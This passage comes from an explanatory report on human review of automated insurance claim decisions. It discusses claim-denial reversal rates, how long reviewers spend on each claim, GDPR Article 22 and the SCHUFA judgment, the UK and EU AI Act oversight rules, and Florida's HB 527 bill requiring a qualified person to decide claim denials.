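| nH Predict, as alleged | about 0.2% | about 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

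People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. Suppose 20 of 100 denials are wrong. If 17 of those 20 patients appeal, along with one patient whose denial was correct, 94% of appeals will succeed even though only 20% of denials were wrong. But some patients may be too ill to appeal a denial that was plainly wrong.

A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may include documents that the reviewer didn't have. In Medicare's reviews of home health care in 2024, 51.6% of first-level appeals succeeded. According to Home Health Line, the most common reason was that the care provider sent documents missing from the original request. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that the contractor doing the reviews was 97.7% accurate that year. That rate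 may include approvals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Insurers may also concede cases they could have defended. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's public quality rating. The Senate staff suggest this may be why insurers reverse so many denials themselves. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. A rate this high suggests that either the first decisions were very poor or the company had little interest in defending them.

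Reversal rates also vary between types of care. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) covers a companion report on the same month, when insurers denied 54% of requests for rehabilitation facilities and reversed 43% of the denials that were appealed. Judged only by reversals, the reviewers were much more accurate about rehabilitation than about nursing facilities, even though they denied more than four times as large a share of rehabilitation requests. The inspector general said the data couldn't show how many denials were improper. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files.

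HHS OIG (2022) audited a random sample of 250 denials of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay, issued by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every case file, and doctors examined the medical records for some of them. The audit estimated that 13% of the denied authorisation requests and 18% of the refused payments met Medicare's coverage rules. This is the strongest evidence on how often reviewers wrongly refuse claims, because the sample didn't depend on who appealed. But the audit doesn't separate decisions made with software from those made without it, and it excludes wrongful approvals.

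A motor insurer that counted how often repair shops won disputes over removed calibrations would have the same problem, because it wouldn't know how many of the shops that gave up were right.

### How long reviewers spend on a claim

The shortest reported review times come from Cigna, another US health insurer. Its PxDx system checks whether Cigna accepts a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis, and flags mismatches for a doctor to deny. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

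Someone who signs off a batch of 50 claims in a minute without opening any of them produces the same 1.2-second average, so the figure doesn't show that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for low-cost tests and procedures, and that it doesn't deny care because patients have already had the treatment. Those patients may still have to pay for it. Cigna is defending a lawsuit over the system. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

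Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors evidently weren't reviewing cases individually. The simplest explanation is that Cigna's process let them deny claims without opening the files. If so, a smaller caseload or better training wouldn't necessarily change much. Complacency is a poor explanation because it implies that the doctors were supposed to check each file and gradually stopped. The reported figures don't show that they wanted to check the files but lacked the time, or that Cigna rewarded them for agreeing with the automated decisions.

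The figures that circulate for motor claims are much less precise. Mark Fincher, whom BodyShop Business identified in 2024 as a vice president of CCC, said in an industry webinar that adjusters have up to 100 open claims each. He was explaining how AI could help them summarise files and find urgent ones. Collision Repair Mag's undated account of the webinar gives no data to support the number, and "up to" suggests it is a maximum.

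Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) cites a J.D. Power study in which car insurance claims took an average of 22.3 days to resolve. An adjuster with a steady 100 open claims of that length would receive about 31 new ones a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 75 minutes in total for each claim, including phone calls and correspondence. This rough estimate suggests that such a caseload would make a careful check difficult but not impossible.

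In a small poll by Claims Journal, 39% of adjusters chose workload as their biggest challenge, ahead of adopting AI and other technology at 30%. Taylor reports that employment among US claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. If the number of claims had stayed the same and software had taken over none of the work, each remaining adjuster would have had about 27% more claims. Software has probably taken over some of the work, so the real increase should be smaller.

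The other common figure, about five minutes to review an AI estimate, concerns repair shops. Collision Repair Mag's *AI INTAKE TOOLS MOVE ESTIMATES UPSTREAM* attributes it to Bill Brower of Solera, who spoke at a trade show in Las Vegas on November 4, 2025. In the method he described, an office worker photographs the car and an estimator then reviews the software's draft. Brower was promoting this method and gave no measurements. His remark isn't evidence of how long an insurer's appraiser spends on a draft.

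Five minutes to review an estimate of 130 lines, the shortest in the contest between 16 estimators, allows just over two seconds per line. The estimator might see that the software has chosen the wrong panel, but would hardly have time to find the carmaker's procedure and check whether the radar needs calibration. The short review matters less if the shop uses the draft only to book the repair and someone checks the full plan after dismantling the car.

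There is some evidence of heavy workloads in motor claims handling, but none that directly links them to missed errors. No published evidence seems to show that a motor insurer rewards appraisers for agreeing with AI. An insurer could investigate both by first checking a random sample of approved estimates for missed errors, then comparing those errors with the appraisers' caseloads and bonuses.

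## When a decision counts as solely automated

European and British data protection laws give people extra rights when a decision about them is solely automated. A formal human sign-off isn't enough to avoid this, such as when a doctor signs off a batch of denials without opening the files. An insurer that adds a reviewer therefore needs to know how much reviewing takes a claim outside those rules. American sole-basis rules, which forbid insurers to base certain decisions only on software, depend on a similar distinction.

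### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a motor claim probably has such an effect, because it determines what the driver receives under a contract. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing someone's behaviour.

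If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An insurer would probably rely on the first exception, arguing that it needs automation to fulfil its insurance contracts. That argument looks weak when competitors still use adjusters to settle the same kinds of claim. The second exception may be more useful for fraud checks, because the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) mention laws that allow automated fraud monitoring.

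An insurer that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must let the driver obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. But this review happens only on appeal, after the insurer has refused the claim. Because an injured driver's treatment claim involves health data, the insurer also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest to decide it automatically.

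In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed. Claims software that stops a payment whenever a fraud score is high works in much the same way, although a delayed repair payment is usually less serious than a lost income.

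A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person is involved. As Rijo notes, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require the person's involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review".

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered Article 22 in a case about a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

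In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that the lender refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally wouldn't have the information. The judgment describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if the person affected never invokes the Article.

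The closest parallel in motor insurance is a fraud score that an insurer buys from a supplier. If adjusters refuse 98 of every 100 claims that score above a threshold, the score would probably count as a decision, even though an adjuster signs each refusal. The supplier would then need one of the three exceptions and would have to explain its method. According to Rijo, the Court ruled in 2025 that such an explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must take that claim to the regulator or a court and can't simply refuse to answer.

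The judgment's meaning is less clear for an insurer that builds its own software and employs the adjuster. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment broadly, as holding that even if bank staff were involved, it was enough that they followed the score almost every time. But the Court didn't examine how bank staff handled applications and relied instead on the German court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The gap in protection is also smaller when one company holds both the software and the claim file. An adjuster who nearly always accepts the recommendation may not count as a real reviewer, but the SCHUFA judgment alone doesn't settle this.

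A high agreement rate, like a low override rate, does not show whether an adjuster reviewed the claims. If the software is right in 97% of the refusals it recommends, an adjuster who judged every file perfectly would have about a 22% chance of finding nothing to change in a sample of 50. An adjuster who accepted every refusal without opening a file would produce the same result. A regulator would therefore need evidence of what the adjuster did with each claim.

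### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

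A British insurer has more freedom than one in the EU. It can generally refuse a claim automatically if it tells the driver about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review has to happen for every decision, before the insurer applies it. If a supervisor spot-checks 5% of refusals, the other 95% are still solely automated.

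Designing the software doesn't count as human involvement in its later decisions. However, the ICO doesn't class a decision as solely automated if the system only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. By that reasoning, software makes its own decision when it assesses whether a driver's story is believable, but not when it rejects a claim because the policy had expired.

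The ICO took a similar view before the Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes its warning that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An employer would struggle to meet that condition if it set a target like the one alleged at naviHealth, where staff reportedly risked discipline for straying from the predicted length of stay.

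The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An unused "reject" button would probably keep a decision from being "entirely automated" under that test, but it wouldn't satisfy the ICO's criteria for everyone else.

The ICO's criteria may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that consultation closed on May 29, 2026 and that the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer. But on November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect until 2027. Ministers can also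 make regulations that specify whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations apply this concept inconsistently.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law distinguishes decisions that involve a person from those that don't. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead concerns whether people are equipped to oversee the software. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

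- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case; and
- interrupt the system safely.

The duty concerning automation bias may be the weakest of these, since warning people beforehand did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's second experiment.

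Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines still treat a system with a human reviewer as high-risk, and that human oversight is one of the duties that come with that classification.

Most motor claims software seems to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. The insurance entry in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, according to Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026). William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, which summarises the Commission's draft, says that even a health insurer's software isn't high-risk under that entry if the insurer uses it solely to manage claims.

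The other way AI can be classified as high-risk is by being a safety component of a regulated product. Repair estimating software probably doesn't qualify, because it isn't a component of the car. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists lane assistance in vehicles as an example, because its failure could endanger people. A repair estimate that omits a radar calibration can also endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describe this route as covering AI that affects the safety of regulated products, so someone could argue that it includes estimating software.

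Software that monitors the appraiser is more likely to be high-risk than software that assesses the car. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat as high-risk AI that employers use to evaluate workers' performance, including the quality of their work. An insurer that used AI to rate its appraisers would probably have to comply with Article 14 for the rating system, even if it didn't have to for the estimates.

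None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date.

### One refused claim with four kinds of review

Suppose the driver with the cracked bumper claims on their own policy. The insurer's software compares the photos with the driver's account, classifies the damage as older than the crash, and recommends refusing the whole claim. A refusal would leave the driver to pay for the repair, so we assume it has a significant effect.

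| Review before the refusal | Is the refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews it | Yes |
| An adjuster clicks "approve" without reading the file | Almost certainly |
| An adjuster reads the file and can change the result | Probably not |
| An appraiser inspects the car and can change the result | No |

If nobody reviews the recommendation, an insurer in the EU can send the refusal only if one of the three exceptions applies. A British insurer can send it, but has to provide the safeguards.

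An adjuster who only clicks "approve" makes almost no difference to whether a decision counts as solely automated. The insurer can point out that the adjuster was free to reject the recommendation, but its records may show 40 approvals in five minutes, which is too fast to have reviewed each claim.

An adjuster who reads the file is probably meaningfully involved in the decision, even if they agree with the software. A short note of their reasons would help prove it. But even a careful adjuster can be wrong. If the photos show an old rusty scratch beside a new crack, the adjuster might, like the software, conclude that all the damage is old.

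An appraiser who removes the bumper might find a bent bracket with clean, bright metal at the bend, which suggests recent damage. Neither the software nor the adjuster had that evidence. The inspection makes a wrong refusal much less likely but gives the insurer little extra legal protection, because the adjuster's reading of the file was probably enough to keep the decision from counting as solely automated.

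Whether a refusal is solely automated also depends on what the appraiser does and when. If the appraiser only uploads new photos and the software then decides, the refusal is still solely automated, because the ICO doesn't treat entering data as involvement in the decision. If the appraiser inspects the vehicle after the driver has contested the refusal, the ICO calls this human intervention (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The inspection may correct the result, but the original refusal was still solely automated.

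### Where the law is unsettled

The EU rule may change. Rijo reports that the Commission has tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. If people had to invoke the right themselves, EU law would move closer to the British approach, and insurers would have less reason to assign a reviewer before anyone complains.

It is also uncertain whether a repair estimate is a decision about a person. The GDPR's recitals describe decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", such as someone's reliability or behaviour. Suspecting a driver of passing off old damage as new fits that description. Deciding whether to replace a bumper is mainly a judgement about a car, although the photos and vehicle identification number can usually be linked to its owner. No court seems to have decided whether that link is enough to make the estimate a decision about the owner.

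Even if an estimate qualifies, a small reduction may not be significant. The ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on someone's finances and health, and mentions the denial of insurance, but it sets no minimum amount. Removing a calibration that costs a few hundred pounds from the estimate has a small financial effect but a potentially serious physical one. The ICO's health example is access to medical treatment, which gives little guidance on a radar that may be misaligned.

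These rules are least suited to unsafe approvals, because the right to human intervention helps only a driver who has a reason to use it. The right also belongs to the person whose data the insurer processed, so later buyers like the Seebachans would not have it for the earlier owner's claim.

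## Who must review an insurance claim and what the review must contain

American legislators have mostly written human review into insurance law instead of giving people general rights over automated decisions. Each bill must specify which decisions need a person, how far that person may rely on software, who is qualified, and how a regulator can check compliance. Florida's House Bill 527 (HB 527), which never became law, covered all four for motor claims.

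### The history of HB 527

An earlier bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 794* (2025), originally required a qualified person to review, approve and sign off on an insurer's decision to deny a claim. By March 2025 a committee had changed the wording. The new version barred insurers from denying a claim solely on the basis of software and required a qualified person to make the decision, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), a staff analysis. The change matters because a person can approve a denial that software has decided.

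Representative Hillary Cassel filed HB 527 that November. Insurance Journal describes Cassel as an attorney for policyholders and the vice chair of the subcommittee that first heard the bill. It went through three versions:

- **As filed (November 2025).** It covered insurers only. The reviewer had to analyse the claim independently of any AI system, check the software's output, and also review decisions made by other reviewers. Denial letters had to identify the reviewer.
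- **First substitute (December 2025).** The subcommittee added workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations, and dropped the duty to review colleagues' decisions. An identification number replaced the reviewer's name in letters.
- **Second substitute (February 2026).** The Commerce Committee removed the word "algorithm" throughout. This is the version the House passed.

The duty of independent analysis remained through every change to the text. The final version, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), requires a reviewer to "analyze the facts of the claim and the terms of the insurance policy independently" of any AI system.

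The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on March 5, 2026. It reached the Senate the same day and died in the Rules Committee on March 13, as did its Senate companion in another committee, according to the Florida Senate's official history, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The Rules Committee had the bill for eight days and has no recorded vote on it, so the bill's failure is little evidence of what senators thought of the wording.

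### Which decisions need a reviewer

The House text requires a human reviewer only for decisions to deny a claim, deny part of it, or reduce a payment, so an insurer could still pay a claim in full without one. The original bill had covered any decision to deny or "adjust" a claim, which could have included ordinary settlements. The subcommittee clarified that the requirement was narrower, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025).

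If the insurer's software removes a radar calibration that the shop has listed, the insurer is denying part of the claim, so the bill requires a person to decide. But like other rules about denials, the bill does not cover unsafe approvals.

The bill doesn't define "reduce", which leaves some common cases uncertain. If software values a written-off car at $14,000 and the owner thinks it was worth $16,000, the owner might call the offer a reduction, while the insurer would reply that there was no earlier figure to reduce. The natural baseline is the amount the claimant or the shop asked for, which would mean that a driver who accepts a low photo estimate without asking for more gets no review.

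Delays aren't covered either. If fraud software holds up a payment for three weeks, the insurer hasn't denied or reduced it, even if the driver is waiting for brake repairs. By contrast, California's SB 1120, a health insurance law in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5494, which Assemblyman Chris Tully introduced on September 14, 2026, is much narrower than HB 527. CollisionWeek reported that it would stop car, home and flood insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a claim, but wouldn't affect other parts of the claims process. An insurer's software could presumably still remove the calibration from the estimate, as long as the insurer paid for the rest of the repair. Insurers might also argue that an automated refusal isn't final while the driver can still ask a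 person to reconsider it, although that reading would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

On November 16, the New Jersey Assembly's science and technology committee advanced a bill on AI in insurance claims, according to Brodner (2026) in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*. Brodner doesn't give the bill's number, but A5494 was before that committee and fits the description. The bill would still need to pass both chambers.

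Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, but none of them covers claims for damaged cars. WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI* quotes the version of Georgia's SB 444 that passed the state Senate, under which decisions about healthcare coverage "shall not be based solely on artificial intelligence systems". Read literally, this includes approvals, but that may be unintended, since the bill's sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, spoke only of patients being denied coverage. The same rule for motor insurance would apply to a repair estimate that omits a calibration, but it would also end automatic payment for a scratched door.

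### Sole reliance and independent judgement

HB 527 sets three separate requirements for denying or reducing a claim. An insurer may not base the denial or reduction solely on an AI system. A "qualified human professional" must make the decision. If AI helped to process the claim at all, that person must first analyse the claim independently, check the accuracy of the AI's output, and determine that the claim isn't payable or that the payment should be lower.

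In the earlier claim, the insurer's software classified the bumper damage as older than the crash. Suppose an adjuster confirms that the policy was in force, sees that the recommendation to refuse looks reasonable, and refuses the claim. The adjuster made the decision, and the insurer can argue that the software wasn't its sole basis because the adjuster also checked the policy. But no person has assessed whether the damage is older than the crash, which is the only point in dispute. The adjuster has probably complied with a sole-basis rule but clearly hasn't analysed the facts independently.

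To assess the claim independently of the software, the adjuster would have to look at the photos, read the driver's account, form a view about the age of the damage, and compare that view with the software's result. Even if the two matched, the driver's claim would have had two assessments instead of one.

A rule against relying "solely" on software is weak because it requires almost no human contribution. An adjuster who gives the software's recommendation 99% of the weight is still not relying on it solely. The SCHUFA judgment partly closed this gap in European law by counting a score as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, but the Florida text has no similar phrase. In Georgia, Representative Todd Jones raised the problem while SB 444 was in a House committee, saying that a clinician could review a case "for a microsecond" and sign it every time. Cigna's doctors reportedly came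 close to doing this with PxDx.

Some laws specify what the reviewer must consider. Under SB 1120, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Indiana's House Bill 1271, enacted on March 4, 2026, covers downcoding, or paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. According to a legal comparison on Digitpatrox, an insurer may not downcode a claim for lack of medical necessity based solely on an automated tool unless a person has first reviewed the patient's medical records. A close parallel in vehicle repair is an insurer paying for a scan when the shop billed for a calibration.

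A rule that names the documents a reviewer must read is easier to enforce than one that requires independence, because a regulator can check whether someone opened a medical record more easily than how they reasoned. But a reviewer can read the whole file and still defer to the software, so neither requirement is enough on its own. A strict motor insurance rule could combine them by requiring the reviewer to consult the photos, the shop's findings and the manufacturer's repair procedure, and to reach a view without using the AI's recommendation.

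The Florida text calls for an independent analysis but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must complete it before seeing the AI's output. An adjuster who reads "refuse: damage predates the crash" and then opens the photos may sincerely believe the analysis was independent, but the experiments on anchoring give reason to doubt it. A rule could require the reviewer to record a view before seeing the output.

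It is also unclear how much of the file may come from AI. Adjusters increasingly work from AI summaries, and one adjuster told WIRED that some of them contained invented details. An adjuster who learns the facts of a claim from an AI summary isn't analysing them "independently of any artificial intelligence system" in the ordinary sense. Read strictly, the bill would have required adjusters to check the original documents for every denial, which would help accuracy but remove much of the time saved. The bill authorised the state's Financial Services Commission to adopt rules for motor insurers, and the commission would probably have had to settle this question.

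Nor does the bill require anyone to inspect the car, so an adjuster could comply fully by analysing the photos at a desk.

### The removal of "algorithm"

The December text, the first Florida House of Representatives substitute, had applied to algorithms as well as AI. It defined an algorithm as a clearly specified mathematical process that uses rules to give prescribed results. That definition would have covered much of the software that insurers use on repair estimates, such as software that rejects any calibration without a supporting document.

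Cassel's own February amendment removed the term, and the Commerce Committee adopted it without objection, according to the Florida Senate (2026). Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill requiring human review before AI‑assisted insurance denials* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, reports that the amendment was meant to avoid covering underwriting systems by accident. If that is right, the amendment went further than necessary, because an exception for underwriting would have been enough. Underwriting means deciding whom to insure and at what price, and the bill concerned only claims.

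The effect on repair claims is hard to predict. The bill defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "may have varying levels of autonomy" and generates outputs that influence decisions. A fixed set of audit rules might fit that definition, because "may" suggests that a system needs no particular degree of autonomy. But an insurer would point out that legislators deliberately deleted the word that best described such rules.

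If the insurer were right, a person would still have to make the decision, because that duty applies whether or not AI was involved, but the sole-basis rule and the duty of independent analysis would no longer apply. An adjuster could then remove a calibration because a fixed rule had flagged it, without opening the carmaker's procedure. It makes no difference to the driver whether a trained model or ordinary code marked the calibration as unnecessary.

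### Who counts as qualified

HB 527 defines a qualified human professional as someone who has authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny a claim and who may use that authority on the claim in question. The second condition rules out a clerk who can only forward the software's recommendation. The bill's predecessor had a looser definition, which listed supervisors, claims managers and licensed adjusters with authority over a claim but did not limit the term to them.

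Neither definition requires the reviewer to know anything about the subject of the claim. A licensed adjuster who has never seen a radar calibration could decide that a car doesn't need one. SB 1120 is stricter because it requires a health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the case. The equivalent for a vehicle claim would be a reviewer trained to repair that kind of car, or at least able to find and follow the carmaker's procedure.

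The *Insurance Artifical Intelligence Model Draft* (2025) defines a qualified reviewer in almost the same words as Florida, with a blank for the state's name. It is a draft law that state legislators could copy, from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers who work on insurance. The wording may have come from Florida, or both may share a source. States that copy the draft will define a qualified reviewer by legal authority unless they add a test of competence.

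### Records, notices and penalties

HB 527 would require insurers to record who made each denial or reduction, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information the AI provided. The times would expose denials made in rapid batches. It would be better to also record when the adjuster opened each file, because the time of a single denial doesn't show how long the adjuster spent reviewing the claim.

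The records would be less useful for finding out how often reviewers disagree with the software. The duty applies to people who deny or reduce claims. If the AI recommends a refusal but the adjuster pays the claim, it is unclear whether the insurer must record anything. An examiner might therefore see only the recommendations that reviewers followed.

Denial letters would have to contain contact details, the reviewer's identification number, and a statement that AI wasn't the sole basis for the decision. Every letter would include the same statement, even when the insurer had used no AI, so a driver couldn't tell from the letter whether software had recommended the denial or why. A more informative letter would state what the software recommended and what evidence the reviewer relied on.

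Some of the people most likely to notice a mistake wouldn't receive the letter, because the bill's duty for motor claims covers written denials sent to "an insured". A repair shop isn't an insured, so it would get no notice if the insurer struck out its calibration charge. A driver who claims against the other motorist's insurer apparently wouldn't get one either.

Insurers would also have to describe their use of AI in their claims-handling manuals, which regulators could examine. Only the part of the bill on workers' compensation has its own penalty clause. House staff put those fines at up to $2,500 for each non-wilful violation, with a limit of $10,000 for violations arising from the same action, and up to $20,000 for each wilful violation, with a limit of $100,000. Regulators could still penalise motor insurers, because the insurance code already allows them to impose fines, order restitution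 and suspend an insurer's licence.

New Jersey's A5494 sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, slightly more than the average American repair bill in 2025. An insurer that issued 40 automated refusals could face up to $200,000. According to Digitpatrox, Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would instead let the insurance commissioner audit a health insurer's use of AI at any time, so insurers would have to keep records even though the bill doesn't require them to tell patients anything.

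The table compares the House text of HB 527 with different wording used elsewhere.

| Element | HB 527 as the House passed it | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Denials, partial denials and reduced payments | A5494: only the final decision to deny |
| Use of software | May recommend, but may not be the sole basis | SB 1120: may not itself deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary |
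| Who decides | Someone with legal authority over the claim | SB 1120: a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues |
| What the reviewer does | Analyses the claim independently of AI, checks the output, and determines the result | Indiana HB 1271: reviews the medical records before downcoding |
| Records | Reviewer, date, time and basis | HB 527 as filed: also any reviews by colleagues |
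| Notice | Identification number, contact details, and a statement that AI wasn't the sole basis | HB 527 as filed: the reviewer's identity |
| Enforcement | Examinations, with specific fines only in workers' compensation | A5494: up to $5,000 per violation |

### The dispute over HB 527

Cassel argued that no Floridian should have a claim denied "based solely on an automated output", according to WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors supported the bill. They have a financial interest, since their members lose money when insurers refuse their claims. According to Citizen Portal's summary, patient advocates and labour groups also testified in favour, and Cassel said the bill arose partly from the class action against UnitedHealthcare, which is still undecided.

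Three insurance trade groups opposed the bill in December, arguing that it could slow claim settlements and that Florida already had laws on fair claims handling. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026), from the business lobby Associated Industries of Florida, similarly argued that the bill would add documentation, disclosure and manual review to existing rules, slow down claims and eventually raise costs for businesses.

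The objection about speed is weak for claims that the insurer pays in full, because the bill doesn't require review of those. It is stronger for reductions. Suppose that out of 10,000 repair claims an insurer refuses 300 and reduces 2,000 others, and that each independent analysis takes 15 minutes. Reviewing only the refusals would take 75 hours, and reviewing the reductions as well would take 575 hours in total. In this invented example, the review time depends much more on reductions than on refusals.

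Even 575 hours, spread across all 10,000 claims, is about three and a half minutes per claim. By the earlier estimate, an adjuster with 100 open claims has roughly 75 minutes for each. Review would therefore add around 5% to adjusters' work if nobody reviews those decisions now, and less if adjusters already examine some of them. The delay could be longer than the work, since a claim may wait days for a 15-minute review. Florida's House staff called the cost "indeterminate".

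Existing law is only partly enough. An insurer that refuses a valid claim can already be in breach of the policy, whether a person or software made the decision. But the driver has to notice the mistake and challenge it, and most people don't appeal. HB 527 would have regulated how insurers reach decisions, and a regulator can examine that process without waiting for complaints. House staff noted that the insurance code didn't regulate insurers' use of AI.

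Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, took a position between the two sides. He told senators in November 2025 that he wanted disclosure and auditing rules and a "human in the loop" who understands what the system is doing, but he didn't ask for a person to decide every denial. His approach would focus more on the reviewer's understanding of the software and less on the individual claim. HB 527 doesn't require reviewers to understand the software.

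Michael Carlson of the Personal Insurance Federation of Florida, which opposed the bill, asked for a regulator-led study instead, according to Citizen Portal. The Florida Channel's *12/9/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported that people on both sides agreed legislators needed more information about how AI works and how companies use it. In a survey that House staff cited, 88% of 193 car insurers said they used AI or machine learning or planned to. That figure combines use with plans and covers every part of the business, so it doesn't show how many refusals begin with an AI recommendation. A study would be worthwhile, but a legislature could also get much of the information by passing the record-keeping duties first.

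### What regulators ask insurers to show

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules for state insurance regulators, has a model bulletin that asks insurers to govern their AI systems through a written programme. Roughly half the states had adopted it by autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. In New Jersey, which is one of them, insurers should describe each predictive model's goals. The state's regulator also emphasises human involvement, according to *New Jersey Adopts NAIC Protocol for Use of AI in Insurance* by the law firm Anderson Kill, which regards insurers' claims decisions as already opaque.

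The bulletin concerns the insurer's controls as a whole. It doesn't require a qualified person to decide each refused claim, so A5494 would still add something in New Jersey, which already has the bulletin.

The NAIC has also been writing a set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. The drafters then revised the document several times, and planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on November 14 to 17. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes what it asks about human review:

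- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether this happens and leaves a record;
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs; and
- whether the review process supports effective oversight, as shown by measures such as override and escalation rates.

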